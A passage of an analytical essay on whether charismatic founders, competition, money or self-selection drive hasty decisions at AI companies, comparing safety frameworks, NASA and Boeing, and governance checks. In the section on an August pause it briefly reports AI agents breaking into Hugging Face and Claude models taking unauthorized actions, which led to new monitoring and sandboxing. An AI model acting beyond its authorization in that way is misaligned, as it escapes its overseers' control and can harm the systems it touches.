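The estimate is uncertain because governors may speak with more feeling when the news is bad, and bad news alone keeps people home. In a laboratory experiment the team also ran, a charismatic speech made conservatives in particular expect others to comply, which made them more willing to comply themselves. The students in Lausanne had shown little sign of this mechanism, so it may matter more when people doubt that others will cooperate.

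In these studies, charisma seems to strengthen whatever the leader asks for. The governors asked people to stay home, Barling's bosses asked for safe work, and the actor in Birmingham asked workers to fill envelopes. Jensen said that "charisma is nothing without substance". Unlike these leaders, Amodei makes two conflicting requests. He asks his staff to be careful and also to keep building some of the most powerful AI systems in the world, and the research doesn't show which request they would put first.

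### Anthropic's safety framework

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had such a framework. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each level required. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

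The policy changed what the company did at least once. By May 2025, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they wouldn't help someone make a weapon, though it had no strong evidence that they would. It turned on the stricter safeguards anyway, including programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these programs. This is the company's own assessment, but Anthropic did treat an unclear test result as a reason for caution, which Brundage feared OpenAI would stop doing.

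Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No general promise; delay only in two specified situations |
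| Protecting models from theft by governments | Required for more dangerous models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level only |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No such duty; the industry should make "a strong argument" at a higher level of ability |

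Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some duties. It now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reports. Anthropic also said that test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might not be able to meet the highest security standards by itself. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because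 admitting it could have forced a very expensive pause.

The old promise had also been weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in a later version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people still took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but they decided that honesty about the limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They may be right, but anyone who trusted or joined Anthropic because of the old promise still has a fair complaint.

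Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations involving very capable models, when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else and when every serious competitor can already make a strong case that its own models are safe. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with even one careless rival. Amodei describes roughly that race when he says that nobody can stop the technology, so the commitment doesn't cover the situation that his own warnings imply is most dangerous. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

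The chief executive and the official who oversees the policy make the final judgment about the risk reports. If they justify going ahead partly by arguing that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and Anthropic's independent trust must also approve. This check is useful because that argument is easy to abuse.

### The Mythos restriction

In April 2026, six weeks after weakening the policy, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at hacking. The policy didn't seem to require this caution. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the organizations could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

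The danger was at least partly real. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less clear that it was much better at finding them. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

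The February revision had removed the policy's references to hacking, so Anthropic's leaders apparently restricted Mythos because they thought they should. This is probably the best evidence that danger framing can make an AI company more careful. But announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is, and Anthropic gave up only about two months of general sales. And a decision that depends on leaders' judgment is easier to reverse next time.

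In the same week that it revised its policy, Anthropic accepted a conflict with the Pentagon over a different limit. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that the company refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful uses" of Claude. A senior Pentagon official responded by calling Amodei a liar with "a God-complex".

### Calls to slow down

During 2026, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly asked for the whole industry to slow down. In June the company published a report calling for a pause in advanced AI development that every country could verify, according to *Anthropic Just Called for a Global AI Pause* (C1, 2026). This short commentary describes the report as more hedged than the headlines about it. In July, Anthropic co-founders signed the employees' statement supporting deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September, Altman joined Amodei's call for slower development.

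Rivals dismissed the June report as marketing based on fear, an understandable suspicion given that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of the company's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. They probably wouldn't have wanted that if they thought the warnings were good for business.

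Outsiders can learn little from these calls about how careful Anthropic is, since a company that asks everyone to pause gives up nothing until everyone agrees. Semafor reports that Amodei and Hassabis both suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation. Williams and Freund point out that, by this reasoning, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong rules than it is.

### The airline comparison

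In August, Gioino (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Amodei's warnings were backfiring. By the 1930s, airlines had learned to keep pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertising because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke this taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security. Then in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and airlines permanently stopped using the word "safe".

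Anthropic ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a narrator asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino cites polls in which most Americans distrust AI, and suggests that Anthropic's warnings make the whole industry look unsafe.

This is plausible as marketing advice but unproven. The polls don't show that Amodei caused the distrust, and he blames the industry for not yet delivering benefits such as cures for diseases. The comparison to an airline is also imperfect. An airline hopes passengers won't think about crashing, but Amodei is asking for regulation, and voters who aren't worried are unlikely to demand it.

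The comparison with airlines doesn't extend to how safely a company operates. Airlines stopped advertising safety but kept inspecting their planes, training their crews and answering to regulators who could ground them. A company can therefore be very careful without mentioning danger to the public, and presumably one that talks about it constantly can still be careless.

### The August pause

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not immediately announce anything similar. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) asks what would make Anthropic pause just before its share sale. Heath noted that OpenAI's new monitoring was expensive, and that investors would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company.

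Anthropic had argued that its models' growing abilities didn't require it to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. But on September 1 it disclosed that it had paused some training after its models took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company said it used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. It also agreed to an independent review with METR.

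Anthropic did act, but OpenAI announced a broader pause two weeks earlier. OpenAI had also had the more public accident, and its framework required a pause at the level its new model might have reached. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own general promise to pause. In this case, an embarrassing accident and a written rule seem to have slowed a company more than a founder's warnings did.

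### Coxon and Hubinger

A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he said both were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. Nolan quotes him as saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios in an interview (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. This makes it hard to say that he was protecting an investment, and it shows that employees can lose shares by leaving.

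The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports.

Few companies have senior staff who would say this about their main product. Anthropic's policy also forbids contracts that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and staff can report violations anonymously. OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing critics with the loss of their shares.

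A company's own warnings about danger probably make such statements easier to make. An engineer at a company that promises only cures might seem disloyal for mentioning extinction, whereas Hubinger was largely repeating what Anthropic tells the world. His remark that Anthropic had no plan went further, because it criticized the company's central project. His statement shows that people at Anthropic can talk about the danger, but it doesn't show that doing so affects release dates. Stronger evidence of employees' influence would be a case where one said that Anthropic should cancel a particular model and managers then canceled it.

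### "We are the careful ones"

Critics of Anthropic argue that its reputation for caution lets its staff race competitors without guilt. If staff believe their company is the responsible one, every lead it gains seems to make the world safer, and slowing down seems reckless. Moral licensing might contribute, though the evidence for it is weak. People can reach the same conclusion without that bias, because each step of the reasoning looks sensible.

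Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that a careful company at the frontier is better than none. It argues that if it fell behind, it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence other developers. It has some evidence of that influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed its example. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks in their laws.

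But influence can also speed up a race. Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot, so Anthropic may have hurried its main rival before Anthropic had a product on sale. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the February revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

Hubinger's estimate shows how much depends on whether Anthropic makes the race safer or faster. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, with about 8 billion people alive. If Anthropic's presence lowers that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves 8 million lives on average, which would justify almost any amount of commercial ambition. If it raises the chance by the same amount, it causes 8 million deaths on average. Nobody can measure a change that small, so staff who want to keep building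 can believe that Anthropic lowers the risk as sincerely as critics can believe that it raises it.

Outsiders can still check whether the company is careful when care hurts its business. Anthropic restricted Mythos for about two months and paused some training after its models misbehaved, and both decisions presumably set it back. It has not yet stopped developing a more powerful model while a rival moved ahead, and since February it no longer says it would.

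## Is the cause the founder, or competition, money and self-selection?

Competition, money, self-selection and ordinary organizational drift could each produce the same silence and early releases as a founder's story. These causes are hard to separate because they all affect the leading AI companies at once, but their predicted effects differ somewhat.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
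|---|---|---|
| The founder's story and authority | Staff avoid criticizing the founder's own project, and conduct changes when the founder leaves | The same failures are just as common under ordinary managers |
| Competition | Companies with very different leaders loosen their rules at about the same time | A company hurries when no rival is close |
| Money | People stay quiet until their shares vest or a share sale goes through | Staff with no shares stay just as quiet |
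| Self-selection | New employees already believe on their first day | Belief grows after people join |
| Drift | Standards slip a little after each release that goes well | Standards drop suddenly, on someone's order |

### The *Challenger* launch

No founder was in charge at NASA when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had warned that cold weather might affect the rings.

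A presidential commission blamed flawed decisions, and its report suggested that managers had knowingly taken a risk to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls starting from the same view and giving it up about a year into the research. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. These records showed that some apparent rule violations were procedures NASA required. For example, commission members were angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review.

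Vaughan also reconstructed, decision by decision, how the normalization of deviance had worked. Each time O-rings came back damaged, engineers analyzed the damage and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight landed safely, that decision became a precedent for accepting more risk. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, including some engineers who later opposed the *Challenger* launch.

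Vaughan traced the pattern partly to money. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget, and its leaders sped up the launch schedule to keep the funding they had. Staff came to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive to replace. Warnings also got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts, but the top-level review covered two pages in ten minutes.

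NASA had delayed *Challenger* three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times, so it wasn't simply reckless. The problem also wasn't limited to the managers of 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls Vaughan's work prescient because NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch, and earlier shuttles had survived similar strikes.

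Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly to the *Challenger* launch, complained to Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because during the dispute a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, which sounds more like pressure than a shared belief. NASA also had a grand mission, though it had no founder. The case is therefore better evidence that warnings can fail without a founder than that they can fail without a story about a grand mission.

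### The Boeing 737 MAX

William Boeing left his company in 1934, more than 80 years before the 737 MAX entered service. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and very weak government oversight.

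Competition and production pressure played a large part in this. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus plane. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes Rick Larsen, a congressman who helped lead the inquiry, as saying that senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures and a "culture of concealment" among the House report's five main factors. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also blame business pressure for Boeing's neglect of safety work on a new subsystem. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had worked on a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

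Boeing had warnings too. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether the plane's new flight-control software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and a false reading from one sensor activated the software before each crash. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 program to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson told Congress that he said the military would have stopped in such a situation, and the program head replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organization. Investigators blamed the plane's design, not its assembly, so stopping production might not have prevented the crashes.

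Official inquiries have their own bias because they start from a disaster and work backward. Fifteen working engineers were on the call before the *Challenger* launch, but the presidential commission asked only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. The House investigators may have made similar choices, and the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote their report.

Disasters at NASA and Boeing show that managers can dismiss serious warnings without a charismatic founder, but such a founder could still make this more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers wrongly dismiss 5% of serious warnings at ordinary companies and 20% at founder-led ones. Ordinary companies would still have plenty of disasters, especially since there are more of them.

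### The romance of leadership

People may also overestimate a founder's influence. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich named this habit the romance of leadership in 1985. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Romance of Leadership* (2007) defines it as a tendency to hold leaders responsible for a company's performance while disregarding other possible influences. Meindl and colleagues cited earlier evidence that leaders affect results much less than people assume. In their own experiments, people gave the leader the most credit or blame when a company did extremely well or extremely badly. Leading AI companies tend to have extreme results, so their founders probably get a lot of credit and blame.

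A well-known extension of the theory comes from a 1987 experiment in which Meindl and Ehrlich found that people judged a company's results more favorably if they thought leadership had produced them. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues (2023) ran two close and two looser replications, reported in *The Romance of Leadership*, and their results didn't support the finding. This weakens the claim that praising a leader makes the whole company look better. The replications didn't test whether people give leaders too much credit.

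People could easily make this mistake about Altman. Employees told the *New York Times* that he wasn't closely involved in daily security decisions, yet someone who hears that OpenAI ignored a security warning may assume he ignored it. People could just as easily give him too much credit for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI never said who made that decision.

Founders often have much more power than the hired executives in most leadership research. Holmes controlled nearly all the votes at Theranos, so blaming her for its conduct hardly overstates her influence. The habit of overrating leaders is a reason to check which decisions a founder actually made, and sometimes a founder made almost all of them.

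### Money and self-selection

If money keeps people quiet, public criticism should increase after shares vest and after employees have had a chance to sell. The OpenAI staff letter of 2023 fits this, because employees signed it while a large share sale was at risk. Coxon and Kokotajlo don't fit. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, and Kokotajlo expected to give up most of his family's wealth. But two exceptions among thousands of employees are weak evidence about the rest. A company could test the idea by comparing people who do the same job but have different vesting dates.

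Money is also hard to separate from the founder's story. Investors pay more for a company they expect to transform the economy, so a founder who promises this can raise the value of the shares that employees are afraid to lose.

Self-selection can leave a company staffed mostly by believers even if the founder never persuades anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 engineers believe delaying AI costs lives. If 40% of those 300 join a company and 5% of the other 700 do, its staff will consist of 120 believers and 35 doubters, making it 77% believers. If 20 of the doubters later quit, the share rises to 89%, and an outsider might think the founder had persuaded doubters to change their minds.

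Self-selection could also explain the open criticism at Anthropic. People who worry about AI are more likely to apply to a company that talks about the danger, and they would probably speak up under a different chief executive too. To separate selection from persuasion, a company could survey employees' beliefs on their first day and again a year later, and compare the answers of only those who responded both times.

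Self-selection is only partly a rival explanation, because the founder's story may have attracted the believers. Cheung said she fell in love with Theranos's vision when she joined. The distinction still matters in practice, because employees who believed before they arrived would probably keep their views if the founder left.

### What competition can and can't explain

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence collected up to June 3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities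 grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

Some of these companies tied their new rules to what competitors do. Their leaders have different personalities and tell different stories, so competition explains the shared retreat better than any one founder's character does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". One company's retreat can also encourage another's, because when a company judges risk relative to its competitors, its rules weaken whenever a competitor lowers its standards.

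But all four companies have a founder in a leading position, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. So the fact that they all retreated doesn't rule out that founders in general are quicker to drop such pledges.

Competition also can't explain why companies in the same race behave so differently. The panel gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI an F. Competition affects all four, so it can explain what they have in common, but the differences must have another cause, such as size, money, the law or the founder. The founder is a plausible cause at xAI, because Musk has openly argued that some safety filters are harmful.

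### Scores for culture and speaking up

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of the companies' published rules. Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Co-founders run both the company with the highest overall score, Anthropic (34%), and the one with the lowest, the Canadian developer Cohere (8%). Microsoft and Amazon, whose founders no longer run them, each scored 18%, the median.

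Three of the criteria concern culture.

| Criterion | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated commitment to managing risk | Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and G42, 50% | Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% |
| Attention to risk in daily work | NVIDIA, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% | Eight companies, 10% or less |
| Protection for speaking up | Anthropic and G42, 90%; Microsoft and xAI, 75% | OpenAI, 25%; most others, 10% or less |

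SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and this help may have improved G42's score. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, before the company dropped its general promise to pause.

The index scores whistleblowing policies separately, using 29 items such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Its overall governance grade also reflects a company's structure and how the company has treated past critics.

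| Company | Governance score (Stelling and colleagues) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 5.4 | C |
| xAI | 16% | 1.0 | F |
| Meta | 15% | 4.7 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 5.6 | C− |

xAI shows how much depends on the method. It scored 75% for speaking up in one study because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, and 1.0 out of 10 in the other because it had disclosed few details of how the protection works. Google DeepMind has the lowest governance score of the five but nearly the highest whistleblowing score, partly because Google described its policy in the institute's survey. Companies can therefore improve their scores by writing more down.

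A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment, either. The index's reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records that were inconsistent with their policies. Alibaba fired an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. Jack Ma, its charismatic founder, had retired as chairman two years earlier.

Even perfectly accurate scores for 12 companies couldn't show whether founders are the cause. With so few companies, a correlation between charisma and safety would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The average correlation between charismatic leadership and speaking up in Zhao and Wu's analysis was 0.396, and a study of 12 companies would usually miss an effect of that size. Nobody has measured how charismatic the 12 leaders are, either. Founder-led AI companies also tend to be younger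 and to pay more in shares, so a difference between them and older companies could have several causes.

The documents are also a poor measure of conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may be more careful in private than its framework suggests, or may break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without sharing the results it had promised. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that focusing on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

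### A founder inside a corporation

Google DeepMind is a useful contrast because Hassabis has a founder's story but not a founder's power. Since selling DeepMind in 2014, he has worked for Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't found either company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence. If a founder's unchecked authority were the main danger, Google DeepMind should be clearly more careful than its founder-controlled rivals.

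Google DeepMind's published rules don't suggest that it is. Version 2.0 of its safety framework named three internal councils to oversee decisions. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" and lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors have already released. The index's reviewers couldn't tell which body could stop a release without top executives' agreement. The company may have kept strong internal checks and simply stopped describing them, but outsiders can't tell.

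The reviewers also noticed a gap between Hassabis's public statements about safety and Google's political conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". The same corporate power that can restrain a reckless founder can also be used to ignore a founder's concerns about safety.

Google's history gives stronger evidence for competition than these documents do. Its executives refused to release Shazeer and De Freitas's chatbot, then hurried out Bard after ChatGPT appeared. Pichai ran Google throughout, so a change of leader can't explain the change in behavior. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, did return for meetings about the company's response, but they came back because of ChatGPT. The technology had also improved by then, which may explain some of Google's new confidence.

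### Weighing a refused warning

A single case can still shift the odds between two explanations. When two OpenAI employees emailed executives a safety warning about monitoring, the executives rejected it, citing the release date. They may have done so because they believed the founder's story, or because rivals and investors put pressure on the schedule. We can start by treating these explanations as equally likely, before considering what the executives wrote.

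Next, estimate how often executives would give this reply in each case. Under schedule pressure, they would usually mention the date, perhaps 80% of the time. If the founder's story were the cause, they would more often mention the mission or the founder's wishes, and might cite the date only 40% of the time. The probability that the founder's story is the cause is then

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3.

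To see why, imagine 200 refused warnings, 100 caused by the founder and 100 by the schedule. Executives would cite the date in 40 of the founder cases and 80 of the schedule cases. So founder cases would account for 40 of the 120 replies that cite the date, or one third.

These percentages are guesses, but only their ratio affects the answer, so 10% and 20% would also give one third. The answer also depends heavily on the starting point, so two reasonable people can read the same reply and still disagree. Someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the founder was to blame should still be about 67% sure afterward.

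A reply that cites the mission would favor the founder explanation. If executives gave such a reply in 30% of cases caused by the founder and 5% of cases caused by the schedule, it would raise the probability that the founder is the cause from 50% to about 86%. Moline's account of his dismissal from SpaceX is evidence of this kind, although it gives only his side, and the dispute was mostly about other complaints.

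Emails from the same conversation should not count as independent evidence. Three independent emails citing the release date would reduce the probability that the founder is the cause to one ninth, but if the same executive wrote all three about the same test, the second and third would add very little, and the probability should stay close to one third.

### How a story can set the schedule

The founder's story may be the reason for the schedule, but the calculation treats the story and schedule pressure as alternatives. A founder who believes patients are dying might insist on a spring launch. Months later, a manager who never thinks about those patients might refuse an extra test because spring is close. This manager would cite the date as often as one racing a rival. Both figures in the calculation would then be 80%, and the probability that the founder is the cause would stay at one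 half.

Some evidence suggests that founders set the pace. Reuters found that SpaceX managers told engineers to test individual parts less because Musk was demanding faster progress. OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have set GPT-4o's launch date around Google's schedule.

A schedule based on a leader's promises can affect employees who don't believe those promises or haven't even heard them. NASA's leaders had promised frequent flights to secure their funding, and engineers worked overtime as a result. One told investigators, "No one has to tell you that schedule is important", because people were working nights and weekends. If an AI founder's promises work in the same way, interviews with staff could find few believers at a company where the promises still determine what gets tested.

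To find out why a company hurried a launch, an investigator would need the planning documents from when executives chose the date. It would also help to know whether the company kept that date when circumstances changed. If a rival postponed its launch and the company didn't, competition with that rival probably wasn't the reason for the hurry.

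## What limits on founders' power have worked?

Limits on founders matter even while the cause of hasty decisions is uncertain, because a board with the power to stop a launch can use it whether the founder's story or a rival's schedule set the date. The simplest test of a limit, and one outsiders can check, is whether it has ever made a company do something its founder didn't want. This test misses cases where a founder quietly drops a plan because the board would refuse it, but supporters can claim that hidden benefit for any board.

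### OpenAI's nonprofit board

Until 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal control of the business. It could overrule managers, put the mission ahead of profit and dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. The directors couldn't stop the staff from leaving for Microsoft, which would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with no employees.

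In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept the change, because both supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. OpenAI dropped the plan after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened. The two attorneys general spent months negotiating over a replacement plan and accepted it in October 2025.

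Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had objected to the original plan, compares the three arrangements.

| Subject | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Always | Not required | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them and approves safety decisions |
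| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The business, subject to the powers above |

This is the clearest case of an outside limit changing a major plan at a founder-led AI company. Jennings's office has an interest in taking the credit, but the coalition also calls the result a substantial improvement on the first plan and says the attorneys general required most of the improvements. The timing gave the attorneys general leverage, because OpenAI wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money and couldn't comfortably go ahead while two states might sue.

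State attorneys general will have less leverage over OpenAI from now on. OpenAI promised in its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) to give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the mission or give up its right to appoint directors. That gives the state time to go to court, but no veto.

The new structure also lets two-thirds of the shareholders remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Removing a majority would take at least two rounds, a year apart, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Still, shareholders could now remove a director who delays a profitable model. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to avoid delays, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

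### The committee that can stop a release

The nonprofit's most relevant power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum, the committee can halt a release even when the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Altman left the committee in 2024, so on paper it can refuse a launch he wants.

The public doesn't know whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever halted a model release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds weaker than halting them. He declined to say whether it had ever done either (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The document detailing the committee's powers is private.

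The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. OpenAI's written rules required it to slow work on Astra, as Axios reported, but the company hasn't said whether the committee played any part in that decision or in canceling GPT-6.1 Astra.

The committee's independence depends on its members, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, counts only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who don't also sit on the board of the business. The review also notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. A director on both boards must disregard shareholders' interests on safety questions, and OpenAI must give such directors annual training in how to do this. The training may help an honest director notice the conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove it.

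The second independent director is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the nonprofit board and the committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A founder who wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose someone with that view. Christiano also asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee should publish how often it has refused or delayed a release, which it could do without revealing anything about the models.

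### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's co-founders were one of the most effective limits on his power at OpenAI. In 2017 he wanted to be majority owner and chief executive of a planned for-profit version of the organization. Sutskever and Brockman refused, writing in an email that the structure would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, and Musk left the board in early 2018. The refusal lost OpenAI a major donor, and Altman ended up with much of the power Musk had wanted, though without the majority stake.

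Musk later sued, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had argued that Musk knew of its plans all along and sued because he couldn't control it himself.

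The verdict didn't settle the question of control, because the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk promised to appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are poorly suited to enforcing a nonprofit's rules. Musk was especially unsuited because he owned a competitor. The attorneys general obtained more from OpenAI than he did, and they had no such conflict of interest and faced no argument that they had waited too long.

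The *OpenAI Report Card* says documents from the trial showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Even when a lawsuit fails to restrain a founder, directors can learn from it what to ask about.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to people who own no part of the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust holds a special class of shares. These shares at first elected one of five directors and were later to elect three. The trustees can also ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, such as confidential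 facts about customers.

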